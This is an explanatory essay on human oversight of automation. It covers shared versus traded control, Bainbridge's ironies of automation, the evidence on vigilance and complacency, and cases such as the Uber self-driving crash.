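# Shared control between humans and automation: the human-in-the-loop assumption and its empirical limits

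## What "human in the loop", shared control and traded control mean

A human in the loop is a person who takes part in running an automated system, usually to catch its mistakes. Pilots watch autopilots, operators watch chemical plants, and radiologists check the output of image-reading software. Automation has a fairly settled meaning. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines it as a device or system that independently performs a function a human formerly carried out. There is much less agreement on how to describe the person's remaining role. Human factors, the field that studies this question, has several terms for that role, and people outside the field, along with quite a few inside it, use them interchangeably.

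For example, a driver may be on a motorway in a car that keeps itself in its lane. A camera finds the lane markings, a computer works out where the car should be, and a motor turns the steering wheel. The driver, who switched the system on and chose a speed, now watches. At roadworks where old markings cross new ones, the car starts to follow the old ones towards a barrier. The driver has to notice this and take over the steering.

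Until that moment the driver was exercising supervisory control, in which automation does the task while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan introduced the term in a 1967 study of controlling a robot from a distance. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the robot needed only to reach some goals by itself while a person set the intermediate ones, so it did not have to be fully autonomous. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), the supervisor plans, programs, monitors, diagnoses problems, intervenes if necessary and learns from experience. People who trust a human to catch a machine's errors are mostly thinking of monitoring, diagnosing and intervening.

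A supervisor can intervene without taking over the task, for instance by lowering the set speed. But when the driver at the roadworks takes the wheel, control passes from the automation to the driver, so the arrangement is also traded control.

### Sharing and trading

The distinction between shared and traded control comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater machines. In shared control, "both human and computer are active at the same time". In traded control, "at one time the computer is active, at another the human is". *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) quotes a slightly stricter passage from Sheridan and Verplank, in which human and computer work on the same task in both cases. At least one of the hard cases below depends on that condition.

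In haptic shared control, a person and the automation both apply force to the same physical control, and each can sense the other's force. For example, a motorway driver keeps both hands on the wheel and steers throughout, while a motor adds a light torque towards the middle of the lane. The driver feels the torque and can go along with it or resist. De Winter and colleagues note that manufacturers already sell simple versions of this as lane-keeping assistance. Two cars that both offer "lane keeping" can therefore give their drivers quite different roles.

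Speed control can also be traded or shared. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car in front, with the driver's foot off the pedal. The driver must take over when a sharp bend hides that car or the traffic requires harder braking than the system can deliver. A haptic gas pedal can use the same sensors, but it turns the gap into a force under the driver's foot. Abbink and colleagues describe a comparison of the two in dense traffic on the expressways around Minneapolis and Saint Paul. Drivers had to disengage and re-engage cruise control each time their speed fell below 40 miles an hour, and had to brake for themselves whenever they needed to slow by more than 2.5 metres per second squared. They preferred the pedal to both cruise control and driving unaided, mainly because the switching annoyed them. Their preference is weak evidence about safety, but it shows that handovers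 are one drawback of traded control.

One car can combine shared and traded control. A driver using a haptic steering wheel and ordinary adaptive cruise control shares control of the steering with the automation and trades control of the speed with it.

The distinction matters because much of what people call shared control is traded control with a human monitor. De Winter and colleagues complain that even human factors experts use "shared control" for any arrangement in which the automation is imperfect and the human matters, an observation they credit to the design researcher Donald Norman. The term suggests a person whose hands and attention are on the task, when the person is actually waiting for something to go wrong. The two arrangements also fail differently. A driver who trades control has to notice trouble and take over in time, whereas a driver who shares control has to interpret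 the machine's push and be able to overrule it. We can therefore learn rather little about one arrangement from an experiment on the other.

Abbink and colleagues favour shared control, but grant that traded control may be preferable where the system can identify every situation that needs a person and give ample warning. The person can then safely attend to something else.

"Shared control" also has a legitimate broader meaning. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Cimolino and Graham, 2022), a survey of 55 systems, applies the term to any tightly coupled collaboration in which a human and an AI control the same system through a common interface. This includes both assistants that nudge the wheel under the driver's hands and Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot, which drives from on-ramp to off-ramp while the driver supervises. The survey records separately who supervises whom, but with a definition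 this broad, readers can't tell from the term alone whether the person is steering or watching.

### A test and some hard cases

Abbink and colleagues proposed a definition meant to settle such arguments. In shared control, a human and a robot (their word for any machine with some autonomy that acts physically in the world) interact "congruently in a perception-action cycle" on a task that changes over time and that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances. Both must therefore act at the same time, and each must both perceive and act. *Honest Evaluations of Shared Human-Machine Control Systems* (Gibo, 2016) gave an earlier wording, which required only that the human could in principle do the task. The human's ability is the more important requirement for safety, since a person can take over from a machine only on a task that a person can do.

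A warning light is not shared control, because it only helps the driver perceive, and the driver does all the acting. The same is true of a decision aid, such as software that recommends a diagnosis, because the physician still decides and treats. Nor is the decision aid traded control, since the software never takes a turn at treating the patient. Much present-day AI also advises and leaves the action to a person, so it falls outside both categories, though its users still have to catch its errors.

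Some military aircraft are aerodynamically unstable and stay in the air because a computer makes rapid corrections that no pilot could make. Pilot and computer are both always active, so this would count as sharing under the looser of the 1978 wordings. De Winter and colleagues say it is not sharing, because the two do different tasks and the aircraft cannot fly if the computer fails. The pilot therefore cannot serve as the computer's backup, and protection against a computer failure has to come from something else, such as a second computer.

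However, the boundary is not entirely clear. Abbink and colleagues exclude stability systems that work beyond human capacity but include exoskeletons, which support people beyond their physical limits. A wearer who could never lift the load alone is much like the pilot who could never steady the jet alone. The difference may be that the wearer's own movement is still part of the lifting, but the definition as written does not include this condition.

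Emergency braking is the hardest case to classify. De Winter and colleagues class it as a variant of traded control in which the automation activates itself and overrides the driver without waiting for a button press. That seems right when the driver is looking elsewhere. But if the driver's foot is already on the brake when the system adds pressure, both are acting at once on a task that either could do, so under the test, control would seem to be shared for that second or so.

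*Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) illustrates most of these distinctions with two people carrying a table, who share control of it. If a plain wagon replaces one of them, it only bears weight and control is no longer shared, but a robot that senses obstacles and steers around them would share control again. A third person who calls "turn around" influences where the table goes but does not share control of it in the usual technical sense. A driver supervising automation is much closer to that third person than to either carrier.

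### In the loop, on the loop, and how much the machine does

Policy documents and engineers often draw a different distinction. A person *in* the loop approves each action before the machine takes it, while a person *on* the loop monitors the machine as it acts and can intervene. A clerk who signs every payment is in the loop, and a manager who watches payments go out and can freeze them is on it. The two roles differ in what happens when the person does nothing. No payment goes out without the clerk's signature, but every payment, including the wrong ones, goes out unless the manager intervenes.

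Human factors researchers use these terms differently. For them, the loop is the cycle of perceiving and acting, and a person who has stopped acting in order to monitor is *out* of it. They would therefore describe the driver watching the lane-keeping car as out of the loop, although that driver is on the loop in the first vocabulary.

Approving and vetoing are two of the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank set out in 1978, which range from full human control to full computer autonomy. At low levels, the computer offers options. At a higher level, it carries out its choice if a person approves, and above that, it does so unless a person vetoes. At the top level, it acts alone.

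A single ladder of automation levels doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In the lane-keeping car, these are finding the markings, estimating the drift, choosing a correction and turning the wheel. Each stage can have its own level of automation. For example, software might diagnose a patient by itself while the physician chooses the treatment, or the reverse.

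Later researchers combined stages and levels into a *degree of automation*. A system has a higher degree if it works at a higher level within a stage, reaches a later stage, or both. This gives a ranking without a unit of measurement, and some pairs of systems can't be ranked. For example, one system might fully automate diagnosis, while another does not automate diagnosis but offers a few treatments to choose from. There is no fact about which is "more automated", because the first has the higher level and the second reaches the later stage.

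Some researchers doubt the whole scheme. The computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) objects to treating automation and human control as opposite ends of one scale, and argues that designers can aim for a lot of both. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models built on the stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The second objection is more damaging because it concerns prediction. The degree of automation is still a handy way to describe how much a machine does, but experiments have to test how well it predicts what the operator will do.

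### The human-in-the-loop assumption

The human-in-the-loop assumption is the belief that a person who supervises, checks or can override an automated system will reliably make up for its failures. Laws such as the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems in Article 14, now rely on this assumption. Researchers have doubted it since at least 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation".

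Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as deliberate human activity that reduces risk by monitoring a system and intervening in it. Whether a person catches errors depends, on their account, on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer is capable of identifying them, and whether the available interventions work. Spelled out for the person on the spot, the assumption comes to five conditions:

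1. The person notices the failure. The driver has to see that the car is following the wrong markings.
2. The person judges the case better than the machine does, and acts on that judgement. Seeing the barrier is no help if the driver supposes that the car has it in hand.
3. The person can regain control in time. This is a matter of seconds on a motorway and perhaps of minutes in a chemical plant.
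4. The person still has the skill. A driver who has hardly steered for years may take the wheel promptly and steer badly.
5. The person has the authority, the information and the time to intervene. Time here means working time: an employer who gives a reviewer a thousand cases a day has withheld it. Flemisch and colleagues treat authority as a prerequisite for control, something a person must have before the moment comes.

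The second condition can reduce accuracy as well as improve it, because someone who overrides the machine when it was right adds errors. For this reason, Gaube and colleagues rank synergy, where human and AI do better together than either alone, above handover and error detection as the most demanding form of effective oversight.

These conditions can hold or fail separately. A driver may notice immediately that the car is drifting but have only half a second to correct it. A radiologist may have enough time and full authority but read a particular kind of scan less accurately than the software does. A plant operator may notice a fault, understand it and know how to fix it, but lack permission to shut down the line. Fixing one condition doesn't fix the others, so an alarm that makes failures impossible to miss won't help a pilot who has forgotten how to fly manually.

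The assumption requires all five conditions to hold at once, so it can often fail even if each condition usually holds. For illustration, if each condition held nine times in ten when the ones before it had held, all five would hold in about 59 per cent of failures. The real figures differ by task and by person, and for some tasks they are in dispute. Even for the lane-keeping driver, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings. Some studies find that drivers look away from the road markedly more often once the automation is on, and others do not.

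## Bainbridge's argument against leaving people as monitors

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that meeting the five conditions takes more than choosing and training good operators, because automation itself takes away the practice and up-to-date knowledge a person needs to step in. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She made two separate arguments, one about taking over from a machine that has failed and the other about checking a machine that makes better decisions than the person checking it.

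### Dividing the work by what each does best

Engineers already had a method for deciding which tasks to leave to people. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that compared people with the machines of the day. According to its comparison, known as the Fitts list, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from cases to principles, and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly and forcefully, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. When the list is used as a rule, each task goes to whichever does it better.

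Bainbridge, following several earlier writers, objected that this ignores how the person and the computer work together, and how the person will stay skilled and motivated. Suppose an operator both adjusts a plant's temperature and diagnoses its faults. Under the list, the computer would do the adjusting and the operator would do the diagnosing. But operators learn how a plant behaves by adjusting it, so diagnosing faults gets harder once the computer does the adjusting.

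Such lists assume that a designer can swap a machine in for a person and get only the intended effects. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, call this assumption the substitution principle and point out that it generally holds only when the parts of a system don't interact. They also say that Bainbridge did not address the principle explicitly, although the operators she describes are a clear case of its failing, because they lose their skill once the machine does the work.

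Fitts and his colleagues were more careful than the people who turned their list into a rule. They warned engineers against assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines broke down, and suggested that machines monitor people instead. They also foresaw that pilots who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some of their manual skill. In 1983, Bainbridge assembled these earlier worries into an argument.

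### The takeover argument

Bainbridge starts by arguing, without giving data, that designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as possible and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and most involve watching that the automation runs properly and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it doesn't.

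Bainbridge had some evidence that taking over requires manual skill. Several studies had compared experienced and inexperienced process operators as they moved a plant from one output level to another. The experienced operators made few adjustments and the output changed smoothly, while the inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge inferred that someone who has spent a long time monitoring may control the plant like a beginner, and may then be unable to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections. However, the studies compared experts with novices, not practised experts with rusty ones. She gave no citation for her claim that physical skills fade when people don't use them, though later researchers have tested it. She added that a takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

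To take over, an operator also needs general knowledge of how the process behaves. People recall best what they use often, and operators learn a process by acting on it and seeing the result. In 1983, Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the operators then monitoring plants, who had once run them by hand, were relying on skills that later generations would never acquire.

The operator must also know what the process is currently doing. Someone in active control remembers the readings and has also worked out what is likely to happen and what they will do about it. Building up this knowledge takes time. Bainbridge wrote that manual operators may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. She gave no source for this. The practice suggests that operators thought they needed the time, but it doesn't show how much worse they would have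 done without it.

Monitoring gives operators neither the practice nor the knowledge needed to take over, because they aren't controlling anything. According to the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited, they also can't watch a display effectively for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Automation therefore leaves operators with a task that only someone already in control could do.

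The conclusion is too strong as a general claim, and some of the contrary evidence is in Bainbridge's own paper. She reports that Ephrath and Young (1981), in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, found manual control better for a single control loop but an autopilot better in a complex cockpit simulator. She describes this as a result about overall control performance, but their title indicates that they studied failure detection, which is closer to the question here. She also cites a study in which pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside were abnormal but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, possibly because the autopilot freed them to think.

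In *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on failure detection, Gawron (2019) found the same split. Kessel and Wickens had people track a moving target and pull a trigger when the system's behaviour changed. Participants detected the change faster and more accurately when they were steering than when they were watching automation steer. But when Ephrath and Curry (1977) had 15 professional pilots land a simulator in zero visibility, the pilots were slower to detect failures on an axis they were flying by hand than on an automated one. They also missed some failures on manual axes, but none on automated axes. The engineer William Rouse suggested that controlling helps a person detect failures if it provides cues about them and leaves enough attention to use the cues, and otherwise only adds to the person's workload.

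Rouse's suggestion fits both sets of results, though he offered it as a conjecture. If he is right, the takeover argument is strongest for people with little else to do and weaker for a busy crew. These experiments compared ways of working over a short period, so they don't show whether people lose skill over years.

### Checking a machine that decides better

The other argument would apply even to an operator with perfect attention and fresh skills. Suppose a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator. If engineers can specify those decisions fully, the computer will make them faster, consider more factors and apply its criteria more exactly. The operator can't redo the work in time to check that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But the company bought the computer because the operator's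 judgement was inadequate for these decisions, so Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task."

The strength of this argument depends on why the company installed the computer. Drivers use lane keeping for reasons other than difficulty seeing the lane, and they can tell when the car is heading for a barrier. Checking a decision can also be much easier than making it. A pilot who can't calculate the most economical route can still see that the proposed one crosses a mountain. A person may also have information the computer lacks, for example that a technician has just disconnected a sensor. So "impossible" seems too strong to me as a general verdict, or at least it should be limited to cases where the checker has no independent information and a bad decision looks much like a good one.

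Bainbridge's one piece of evidence about the burden of checking was a study described in a talk at a 1980 symposium. A computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well. Her remedy was to have the computer use methods and a pace the operator can follow, even when more efficient methods exist, though the company then loses some of the advantage it bought the computer for.

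### Her remedies and their limits

Where stopping is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommended that the plant shut itself down automatically. An aircraft can't shut down in flight, so someone or something must keep it stable. If a process can safely keep running for several minutes, a person may have time to work out what is wrong. For failures that develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, she did not count on a human backup and wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

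Alarms can do the monitoring that people do badly. However, someone must notice when an alarm system stops working, and too many flashing lights will confuse the operator. Even when the alarms work, a person must still diagnose the problem. Strauch's 2017 review *Ironies of Automation*, which borrows Bainbridge's title, gives an example. When an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, alarms alerted a control centre in Edmonton, Canada, almost immediately. The operators attributed them to a break in the flow caused by the terrain, and the supervisors they called in agreed. They ran the pumps twice to raise the pressure, which pushed more oil out through the rupture. They did not learn what had happened for over 17 hours, until an employee at the site called.

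Bainbridge also wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". An automatic controller can hide a growing fault by correcting for it until the fault is beyond control. Strauch describes a Boeing 747SP that lost power in one engine while its autopilot kept compensating for the uneven thrust. The crew did not recognise the problem in time, and the aircraft went into a steep, spiralling dive before they recovered it. A 1968 simulator experiment that Gawron reviews suggests how much obviousness matters. Pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot went dead, but only 5 of 216 in which it steered the aircraft slowly off course. They missed fewer with a caution light.

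To preserve skill, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that was not feasible. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so for extreme situations she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

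Companies may also choose not to provide the practice. Strauch notes that the airline whose Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco in 2013 required pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying. Operators get practice on the job when a system often needs their help. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, might require the greatest investment in training.

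### Accidents, critics and the charge of bad design

Among the accidents Strauch reviews, one on a cruise ship most closely matches Bainbridge's takeover argument. The captain and his deputy gave the automatic navigation system the wrong sea conditions, widened its steering limits to silence an alarm, and left the bridge. The second mate, who did not know about these settings, saw the ship making turns he could not explain. He switched to manual steering and made the turns worse, in growing swings, until the ship heeled 24 degrees and 298 people were injured. Bainbridge had described almost exactly this oscillation. The accident is good evidence that a person needs current knowledge to take over, but weaker evidence that skills fade, because investigators also found that the crew was inadequately trained in the system.

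Strauch picked his cases in hindsight to illustrate Bainbridge's points. Nobody can calculate from them how often monitors fail, because a list of accidents leaves out the times when someone noticed a fault and dealt with it. Accidents also became rarer. In 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in the United States, whereas the two most recent fatal airline accidents he could cite there were in 2009 and 2013. He attributes much of this decline to more reliable equipment, better procedures, closer oversight and better training, but he considers the ironies unresolved. I think both claims can be true, because if automation fails rarely enough, accidents can decline even while people handle the remaining failures badly.

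Hollnagel and Dekker object more broadly that human factors treats people as unreliable machine parts whose variability designers should remove. Designers plan for the work as they imagine it, and people adapt to make the system function under real conditions. Hollnagel and Dekker cite anaesthetic teams who had to reconfigure a new monitoring display before each procedure so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. On this view, people contribute to safety throughout the day, so an argument centred on rare takeovers understates their contribution. But the paper is conceptual and presents no new data. Adaptation can also go wrong, as it did for the second mate. Hollnagel and Dekker agree that variability must stay within acceptable limits, but they offer little guidance on how to tell beforehand which adaptations will be safe.

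Another objection is that the ironies describe poor design rather than automation itself. Donald Norman argued in 1990 that the problem was inappropriate feedback, not too much automation. This objection has considerable merit. In the San Francisco accident, the automatic throttle had stopped controlling the aircraft's speed, and the only indication was a small visual cue, with no sound. How a system involves its user also matters. Gawron describes an experiment in which 30 maritime students diagnosed faults with one of two aids that gave the same advice. Students whose aid did the whole diagnosis took more incorrect actions than those who had to enter values themselves. After the experimenters removed the aids, the students who had entered values also approached problems in a more structured way.

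Better feedback helps people notice and understand a failure, but it can't replace practice or let them check decisions they can't judge. Bainbridge also saw a problem with displays that show the correct values. If a computer can work out those values, it can do the monitoring too, and then someone has to monitor that computer. To answer the takeover argument fully, a designer would have to keep the person doing some of the work, as the more successful maritime aid did. The design objection therefore largely agrees with Bainbridge's own proposal that computers should support human decisions.

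## Why people miss the failures of reliable machines

The other conditions matter only once someone notices that the machine has failed. People fail to notice for three reasons that experimenters can partly separate. The first is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals as a watch goes on. Second, people who are wide awake may miss a failure because they have learned from experience not to expect one. Third, they may be complacent, meaning that they check the machine less than its reliability warrants. These causes call for different remedies, since rest helps a tired watcher but does little for someone who has stopped looking after seeing a machine work a thousand times.

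### Long watches and rare signals

During the Second World War the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested this by having people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step a second, for two hours. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once, which happened about a dozen times every half hour. Mackworth reported in 1948 that people caught about 85 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and roughly three quarters of them after that. Performance declined but did not collapse, which only partly supports Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching.

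A watcher can start missing signals because they become harder to tell from the background, or because the watcher wants more evidence before responding. In 1979 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman separated these two causes using signal detection theory, which estimates both from a person's correct detections and false alarms. According to *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, an online reference page, he found that people become less able to tell signals from the background only when the task demands memory and events come quickly. In other tasks they mostly become more reluctant to respond.

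Some of that reluctance is reasonable, because when failures are rare, most odd-looking readings mean nothing. People also learn how rare failures are from their own limited experience. If a machine fails on average once in 1,000 cases, someone who has watched 1,000 cases has about a 37 per cent chance of having seen no failure, and could sensibly conclude that it never fails.

In *Inattention to Rare Events*, the economists Mackowiak and Wiederholt (2011) modelled people who can process only limited information and must decide which situations to plan for. These people are unprepared for a situation when it is improbable and the right action in it is unrelated to the right action in normal times. This describes a supervisor's job quite well, since the right action is nearly always to do nothing, until a failure requires intervention with little notice. The model is not evidence about operators,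 but *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports a similar effect in an online fact-checking experiment, where people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction.

### The experiments on constant and variable reliability

The best-known evidence for complacency comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which reports two experiments that tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the first experiment in some detail.

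In that experiment, 24 adults did three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window, and they switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. The third task was to watch four gauges, and a computer did most of it. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a gauge's pointer shifted away from its normal position. Usually the computer detected the fault, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault corrected itself.

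For some participants, the computer caught the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9 out of 16, and left the rest to the person. For the others, its reliability alternated between these two levels from block to block. Everyone worked through 12 blocks, and the experimenters switched the automation off for the last two.

The constant and variable groups did not differ reliably in the first block, but people with variable automation caught significantly more of the failures in all 11 later blocks. Their detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the rate in the constant group stayed low. When the automation stopped, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

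The vigilance decrement doesn't easily explain these results, because the variable group watched for just as long and improved. The constant group was also able to see the malfunctions, since both groups had detected them at similar, high rates when they did all three tasks by hand. Low expectation of failure doesn't easily explain the pattern either. Both groups faced an average of 4.5 failures per block across the two schedules in each condition, and within the constant group, people who faced seven failures per block did not do significantly better than people who faced two. However, with only 24 people spread over four schedules, a real difference could have gone undetected.

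Parasuraman and his colleagues proposed that when a machine always behaves the same way, people decide early how good it is and then stop revising that judgment. On this account, consistency matters more than the level of reliability, at least within the range they tested.

In the second experiment, watching the gauges was the only task. Parasuraman and colleagues report that detection was very efficient and that changes in reliability made no difference. So complacency, at least here, required another task competing for attention. This fits the last section's contrast between operators with little to do and busy crews, but also complicates it, because other work can keep a person from looking at the automation even if having no work makes the watch dull.

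The simulation differed from most real supervision in ways that limit what it can prove. Two failures in ten minutes is frequent for an autopilot. A missed malfunction also had no consequences, because the fault disappeared after ten seconds. The experimenters had told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, although they added that the automation was imperfect and that participants had to catch what it missed. Someone who rarely looked at the gauges was therefore partly following instructions. However, the variable group caught more failures without doing significantly worse at the other two tasks, which suggests that the constant group could have looked at the gauges more often with little harm to those tasks.

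### Is a missed failure evidence of complacency?

The word complacency mixes an attitude with a behaviour. NASA's aviation incident reporting system defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to poor vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki criticised researchers in 2000 for inferring complacency from missed signals alone. Even a person who divides attention perfectly will sometimes be looking at the wrong gauge when a fault appears, so a miss is evidence of complacency only if the person looked less often than was optimal. Moray and Inagaki also objected that calling behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", in a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance.

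A small calculation shows how strong their objection is. A check is worthwhile if p × d × L is greater than c, where p is the probability that the machine has failed, d is the chance that the check catches the failure, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the effort of checking. Suppose that software processes invoices and gets one in 1,000 wrong, so p = 0.001. A clerk takes one minute to check an invoice and catches an error eight times in ten. An uncaught error takes 1,000 minutes to fix. The expected gain from a check is 0.001 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 0.8 minutes, which is less than the minute the check takes. Over 10,000 invoices, checking every one would take 10,000 minutes and save about 8,000, so the clerk would do better to check none, even though all ten or so errors would be missed.

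But whether a check is worthwhile depends on who bears the loss. Suppose the clerk loses 1,000 minutes to an error, while the company, which also loses customers, loses the equivalent of 10,000. A one-minute check is then worth eight minutes to the company. The clerk and the company can agree about how often the software fails and still disagree about whether to check it. When an error gets through, the company will probably call the clerk complacent, although the clerk responded sensibly to incentives the company set.

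Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on how reliable the software is. If a new version makes only one error in 10,000 invoices, a check is worth 0.8 minutes even to the company, so it should stop doing checks that take a minute. The remaining errors will then get through. The better the automation is, the harder it is to justify the time spent checking it, which challenges the assumption that a human check makes good automation even safer.

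The calculation assumes that people know p, which they often don't, and that a check is a single decision, but someone watching gauges has to decide how often to look. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson worked out an optimal pattern of looking for a simulation like Parasuraman's and applied it to earlier data. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than people in other conditions. However, they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient as their trust grew. The best pattern of looking in this model didn't depend on the automation's reliability, unlike in the invoice example, so a model that assigned penalties differently might lead to a different conclusion. Still, the analysis makes it harder to treat the original result as clear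 evidence of complacency.

Counting people's checks is a more direct test. In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed its faults. Participants could verify each diagnosis by looking up readings, and the experimenters recorded which ones they looked up. Participants looked up fewer readings than they needed to verify the diagnoses. This addresses much of Moray and Inagaki's objection, because it measures checking against a standard that doesn't depend on whether the person missed anything. But looking up every reading needed for certainty may still take more effort than it is worth.

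Parasuraman and Manzey accepted that attention was central. Their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. On this account, operators can be complacent without being lazy or smug, because they attend to the tasks that seem to need it, and reliable automation seldom does. This explains why the effect disappeared when the gauges were the only task. It doesn't settle whether operators were right to attend to other tasks, so whether a given operator checks too little still depends on the consequences of missing a failure and of neglecting the other work.

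### Watching a car drive

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and did not correctly predict her path. The driver had been looking at a mobile phone and looked up about a second before the collision. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

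The investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's failure to deal with automation complacency as one of the contributing factors. The car was a prototype on a public road and could kill someone, so a driver who looked at a phone for seconds at a time was checking the road too little by any reasonable standard. Moray and Inagaki's objection therefore has less force here than in the laboratory. But the crash also shows how an organisation can fail to supervise the people who monitor its machines. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and although it could review video of its drivers, it rarely did.

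Studies of ordinary drivers are better evidence of how common inattention is than a single crash. Vasta and Biondi combined 41 studies (1,482 participants) that compared manual driving with partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. With the automation on, drivers looked at the road less and at other things more. The average difference was about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign that selective publication had inflated it.

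The evidence that drivers turn to other activities, such as using a phone, is weaker. The pooled result showed a small increase, but three simulator samples accounted for most of it. The increase in the on-road studies was small enough to be due to chance, and there were signs of publication bias. In one long-term study, one group of drivers did more visual and manual side tasks with the automation on, but the other group did not.

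Vasta and Biondi found no overall difference in mental workload between manual and partially automated driving, which gives little support to their suggestion that drivers look away because supervising the car leaves them bored and underloaded. Drivers tended to rate automation as easier, though not reliably, and reaction-time tests suggested it was slightly more demanding. The boredom explanation may still hold for experienced users. In one study of 16 drivers, only those already used to such systems said automation reduced their workload, and in another, experienced users did more side tasks with it on.

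The meta-analysis did not measure missed failures, and a driver who looks away does not necessarily miss one. Some drivers use their spare attention well. In one simulator experiment, drivers with automation spent more time looking at cues to what the traffic ahead would do. De Winter and colleagues also cite cases in which automation improved situation awareness, the grasp of what is happening and what will come next, because motivated drivers no longer had to attend to steering. However, in a simulated partially automated car, drivers detected fewer hazards as a 40-minute drive went on, and they did worse when the monitoring was more demanding.

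### What helps people keep watching

Training with failures has the most direct experimental support. In the 2008 process-plant experiment, participants who had experienced failures of the diagnostic software during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail. This training reduced complacency but didn't eliminate it. The experiment was short and had only 24 participants, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, and a year of faultless operation may well undo it.

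Rotating watchers counters the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that people who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests kept up their initial performance. But in the 1992 report, the constant-reliability group was already doing worse than the variable group in the second ten-minute block, much too early for a change of shift to help. A fresh watcher who also trusts the machine will check it as rarely as the last one did. Having a second person watch at the same time helps only if the two don't rely on each other the way they rely on the machine.

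Carmakers have mostly tried to detect inattention and warn the driver. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) compared systems that seven manufacturers released around 2017, and only General Motors used a camera to watch the driver. Most of the others relied on signs such as pressure on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply while looking at a phone. The warnings could also be slow. In owners' videos of Tesla's system, the first beeps came about 15 seconds after a silent message on the dashboard, by which time a car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour has covered some 460 metres.

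Cameras have since become more common. They suit the problem better because they can detect whether a driver is facing the road, though not whether the driver expects the car to fail. Monitoring also helps only when someone or something responds to it promptly, and Uber seldom reviewed its video.

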